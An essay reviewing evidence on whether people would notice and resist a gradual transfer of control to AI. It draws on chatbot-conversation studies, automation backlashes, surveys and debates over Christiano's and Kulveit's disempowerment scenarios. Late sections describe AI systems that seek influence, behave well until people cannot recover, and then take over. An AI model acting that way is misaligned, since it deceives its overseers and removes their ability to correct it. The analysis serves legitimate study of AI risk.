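In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for problems more serious than a wrong answer to a puzzle. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to identify conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. By their definition, losing a skill or deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself.

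Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

In most of these conversations, users sought the chatbot's direction voluntarily. They asked whether they were in the wrong, what they should do and exactly what to write. They often seemed to use the chatbot's words unchanged, and they seldom pushed back. In most conversations where people handed over personal decisions, they kept returning for help with decisions of similar consequence, but in a substantial number they delegated increasingly consequential ones. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not see whether a person delegated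 more from month to month.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential also got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values. In about 50 conversations, people had sent messages the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

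This resembles the retirement party problem, because people found out what they had given up only when they saw the result. Those who came to believe something false may never find out. Their conversations had above-average ratings, and most still held the belief at the end.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which. The increase also doesn't show that individual users were giving up more control.

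Some people did protest the loss of the chatbot. Those who depended on it most were distressed by message limits and by the prospect of losing a conversation. They were defending their access to help, much like the workers who feel deprived when they can't delegate to AI.

### From under 1% to 26% in six months

Anthropic has quickly and willingly let its AI model, Claude, lead more of its research. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share grew by a constant percentage each week, it doubled in six weeks or less. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

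Anthropic builds the model, wants it to do research, and benefits if it does the work well, so no outsider took this work away. Individual researchers may have had less say or may miss leading projects, but the estimate covers only who led the work, not how anyone felt about it.

The estimate also can't show whether the reliance was justified. Claude may have been given each new task because it did the previous ones well, and handing work to a system with a good record is not a failure of control. But a good record takes time to build. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one task in 1,000, a supervisor would need to check about 3,000 similar tasks thoroughly and find no serious errors. When Claude's share of the work doubles every six weeks, at least half of that share was handed over in the past six weeks, and the newest tasks may differ from those it has done well.

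## When has the public pushed back against automation, and could that keep people in control?

Anthropic willingly handed research to Claude, so nobody had an obvious reason to protest. People have publicly resisted other automated systems, and sometimes they got what they wanted within a week.

### Four disputes

During the pandemic, England's government cancelled the 2020 school exams and asked teachers to estimate each student's grades. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the estimates with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. On 13 August, students who needed their A-level grades for university learned that the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades. A strong student could lose a top grade because few earlier students at the school had earned one, and could do nothing to change that record. Students protested, and on 17 August the government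 gave everyone the teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if it was higher.

OpenAI gave way about as quickly. On 6–7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% described an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

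Some of the posts look like reactance. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Posts with those words were no more likely to express grief or betrayal. But only 31 posts used them, and people who write "forced" may already be more inclined to write about rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

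The users' victory was also temporary. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. In August 2025, users regained the model they wanted, but OpenAI still decided which models to offer.

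About 22,000 Colorado households had joined a voluntary programme that let their utility, Xcel Energy, adjust their thermostats on hot days in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Customers could normally override the adjustments, but not on 30 August 2022, during what the company called an energy emergency. They complained to reporters and on social media, but the controls unlocked because the emergency ended, not because of the complaints. Customers had been able to override the adjustments for years, so they had come to expect it regardless of what the programme's terms allowed.

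Public authorities can also resist automation. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These restrictions take a freedom from students, so any reactance is likely to be against the bans rather than the technology. It's too early to know whether the restrictions will last. New York's January 2023 ban on ChatGPT lasted about four months.

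### Two quiet transfers

Drivers chose to let satellite navigation plan their routes. It spread over about two decades through individual purchases and downloads, and drivers can still ignore it, though they may find that harder than they expect. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years after the first tests, but among these, heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory.

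People have objected to navigation apps for other reasons. In 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed its side streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. Residents could see the traffic, but drivers have no similarly visible sign that they are forgetting how to navigate.

Software took over choosing what people see first in their news feeds. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied didn't know that software was selecting which of their friends' posts appeared. People did resist when a platform announced an abrupt change. Lai mentions #RIPTwitter, a hashtag that users adopted in 2016 after reports that Twitter would start ranking posts. Twitter introduced the ranking anyway but let users turn it off.

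| Change | How sudden | Who was visibly responsible | What people expected | Did resistance work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, 2020 | One morning | The government and Ofqual | Grades that reflected their own work | Yes, in four days |
| Thermostats, 2022 | One afternoon | The utility | To be able to override the setting | No |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Overnight | OpenAI and its chief executive | To keep using the model they knew | Yes, for about six months |
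| School AI bans, 2026 | Announced within one month | The school districts | To use the same tools at school as at home | Too early to say |
| Satellite navigation | About two decades | Nobody in particular | To be able to ignore the suggested route | Drivers hardly resisted |
| Ranked news feeds | Years, with some abrupt steps | The platform, if users knew about the ranking | To see what their friends posted | Partly, where platforms kept an unranked option |

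The sudden changes with an obvious culprit met the most resistance, as reactance theory predicts. However, these cases can't test the theory, because resisted changes are much easier to find than unresisted ones. Suppose a sudden change and a gradual one each draw 10,000 complaints. The complaints about the sudden change make the news if they all come on the same day, while those about the gradual change go unreported if they are spread over five years, at five or six a day.

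The list also leaves out sudden changes that nobody minded, which probably include most software updates. A fairer study would start with every feature that a group of companies removed or automated over several years, then look for complaints.

### Wanting control and using AI anyway

Surveys partly avoid this problem, because they also reach people who never protest. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that in 2025 a majority of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, a news report on Pew's research, puts that share at 57% and adds that 61% wanted more control.

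If both figures describe the same respondents, between 18% and 57% wanted more control and felt they had little or none. These people are the most likely to be resigned. Some of the others may want more control and expect to get it, or feel they have none and not mind.

Other surveys show strong demand for oversight of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation. The share of people who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024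 to 30% in August 2026.

AI use has risen over much the same period. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about a quarter used chatbots every day. The share who used them at all was 49%, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found a higher figure in May, when 65% said they had used a large language model in the past week. The two surveys probably differed in what people counted as using AI, so neither number is exact, but both show growth.

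People can use AI and be angry or worried about it without being hypocrites, just as someone can drive to work and want safer roads. A person who gives up chatbots loses the benefits immediately and has almost no effect on how companies develop AI. The people who are angry or worried are often users themselves. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried, and in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

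In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), government uses of AI increased people's sense of losing control even when those uses were beneficial, with a standardised effect of 0.25. But the researchers had told participants about the AI use. If a tax office starts using AI to sort its post without announcing it, most people will never learn of the change and so won't react to it.

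There is less evidence on whether people see AI's spread as inevitable. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) describes four attitudes in discussions of AI in healthcare: exploratory, cautious, sceptical and resigned. People with the resigned attitude thought that large institutions and economic forces would decide what happened, whatever patients or doctors wanted, and they talked more about adapting to AI than about reducing its risks. One called adoption "inevitable as we progress as a civilization". The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common this attitude is.

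In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it never would. But people can expect a change without thinking it is inevitable. They may come to approve of a restriction they think is certain, but may still fight one they think is only likely.

### From annoyed people to a campaign

A worker who dislikes a scheduling assistant can switch it off without anyone's help, but to change the company's policy on assistants, the worker needs colleagues who share the grievance, someone with the power to grant what they ask for, and a belief that asking together will help.

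In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 effects from earlier research on why people join protests, sign petitions or intend to do so. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. Their correlations were around 0.35, so each factor alone accounts for roughly 12% of the variation. Injustice mattered more when researchers measured it as a feeling, such as anger, than as a judgement that something was unfair. Political identities, such as identifying with a movement, mattered more than identifying with just a category of people.

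The analysis also compared protests over specific events with protests over lasting disadvantages. A sense of injustice and a belief that protest would succeed predicted action better when people faced a specific event. Group identity predicted both kinds of protest about equally well. If this carries over to AI, people may need a stronger sense of belonging to a group before they will resist a gradual transfer of control, because injustice and belief in success would motivate them less.

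England's exam students were well placed to push back because they all received their grades from the same algorithm on the same morning, and ministers could reverse the decision without passing a law. Workers with scheduling assistants switch on different features in different months, so the company has no single decision to reverse. One worker loses track of client visits and another misses a party, and neither has reason to think they have a problem in common.

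Even workers who agree on a demand may leave the campaigning to others. Suppose 200 workers want the assistant to ask before it declines invitations, and winning would gain each of them 20 hours a year. Joining the campaign takes a worker five hours and raises its chance of success by two percentage points. That worker's expected gain in the first year is only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 hours, so staying out seems sensible, even though joining would bring the 200 workers an expected 80 hours in total. Anger or loyalty may get people to join anyway.

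People can also share a concern that no political party represents. Ortutay and Sanders report concern about AI's speed in both US parties, but few people think either party is better at handling it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Voters who want humans to control AI may therefore doubt that voting will achieve this.

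### How a society could lose control gradually

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that societies could lose control of their future without any obvious takeover. AI systems learn by trial and error, so they are best at goals that are easy to measure. It's easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Institutions that rely more and more on such systems may pursue what is measured rather than what people want. For example, police software might lower reported crime by discouraging complaints.

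People would correct the first problems by choosing better measures. Christiano thinks this would eventually become too complicated for them to do unaided, so they would have to hand the corrections over to AI as well. People would also be getting richer for a while, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Everyone might never agree at any one time that things had gone badly wrong.

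The post also describes a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until people can no longer recover from a breakdown. Christiano thinks governments may not respond until they get a clear warning. But if they handle small failures well, there may never be a medium-sized one to serve as that warning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, elections and consumer choice may remain but have less influence. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say.

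In both accounts, competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind economically and militarily. An example with invented numbers shows how this could reduce human control even if nobody changes their mind. Two countries start with economies of the same size. In the cautious one, people make 80% of economic decisions, and the economy grows by 2% a year. In the other, people make 20% of the decisions, and the economy grows by 5% a year.

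| | Start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious country's share of the combined economy | 50% | 36% |
| Share of all economic decisions that people make, weighted by economic size | 50% | 42% |

Citizens of the cautious country have kept all the control they had, perhaps by marching for it. The overall human share still falls because the other economy grows faster, and the growing gap gives the cautious government a reason to give in. This result depends entirely on the assumption that automation brings faster growth. If human checks prevented enough expensive mistakes, the cautious country could grow faster instead.

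### Wouldn't people notice?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". The scenarios include feedback that increases AI's influence, but little that would slow its growth. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, partly because of reactance, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

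People may also resist before they have lost much. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that happens before powerful AI arrives, because people expect it to come. In the sixty-point example, a worker who noticed a pattern of losses could resist a small step because they expected more to follow. Poll respondents who want the government to keep AI under human control may be thinking ahead in the same way.

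Past resistance to automation is a good reason to doubt that everyone will stay quiet, but it is weaker evidence that resistance will preserve control. The Luddites saw what was happening and organised, but they lost. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won terms that stop studios from requiring them to use AI, but studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force once an employer can do without the strikers, and that AI could also help governments predict and shut down unrest.

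Jedlička says this part of their argument is only a sketch, and accepts that the outcome of a revolt is hard to predict. A revolt might change how AI develops, or governments might suppress the revolt and end up stronger. Some countries might still lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, while others, such as those in the European Union, regulate AI more strictly.

A well-known example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, shows why movements are hard to predict. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins prompts the next, until everyone riots. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds,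 so polls about AI may be little help in predicting whether a movement will start.

Politicians could also give people a reason to act together. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop a politician from winning with a campaign such as "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". The commenter thought AI was more likely to concentrate power in a few people's hands than to take it from everyone. Most people would still have little control in that case, but they would have someone to blame.

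Kulveit and colleagues respond that the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to shape both laws and public opinion, so a candidate who opposes them may face voters who get their news and advice largely through AI. If a government redistributes the profits of automation, citizens come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. A candidate who won would still have to deal with foreign competition.

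AI might also help people resist. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they couldn't, they would go on to lose nearly everything, so he thought a long period of partial control was unlikely. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that people would most likely make AI trustworthy enough to avoid catastrophe. He had also acknowledged that the slow decline in his story could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting only a year or so before a robot takeover. In that case, a campaign that needs several years to build support might start too late.

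Another commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* was torn about Shulman's sort of optimism. A person who learns from an AI that something bad is coming can ask how to prevent it. But if someone would rather not disrupt things, an obedient AI may go along with that.

### What the two sides assume

Neither scenario requires people to be indifferent. Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something is wrong, and some to demand reform without knowing what to ask for. This assumption fits the research on quiet transfers fairly well, since most of the Facebook users in the 2015 study didn't know there was a ranking and so couldn't have asked for a different one. Kulveit and colleagues assume that people will often prefer what AI offers at each step, and that those who object will struggle to coordinate.

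Jedlička assumes that people will experience the change as a loss and find others who feel the same way. The cases of sudden change support this, but in most of them someone took away a specific thing on a particular day. A gradual transfer of control might provoke similar resistance if it caused a visible shock, such as mass layoffs, but much less if people mainly noticed better services.

The disagreement about institutions may matter more. Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments look after people mainly because they need them, and that those who hold back will lose out to competitors. Oil states partly support the first assumption, but democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and vote in large numbers. Pensioners may be a special case, though, because they live among workers who expect to become pensioners. The second assumption would be weaker if major powers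 agreed on common limits, although each would then have an incentive to cheat.

Jedlička assumes that unions, laws and political movements will keep enough power to redirect the technology. They had that power in several of the cases above, but institutions still depended on people then. If institutions stop depending on people, the timing of resistance matters as much as its strength. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A society could therefore give up many decisions and still recover, as long as it noticed while its courts, elections and strikes still worked.

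England's students pushed back while a minister could still restore their grades. Even so, the reversal took four days, and by then some popular courses had filled up, so some students who now had the right grades had to wait a year for their places.
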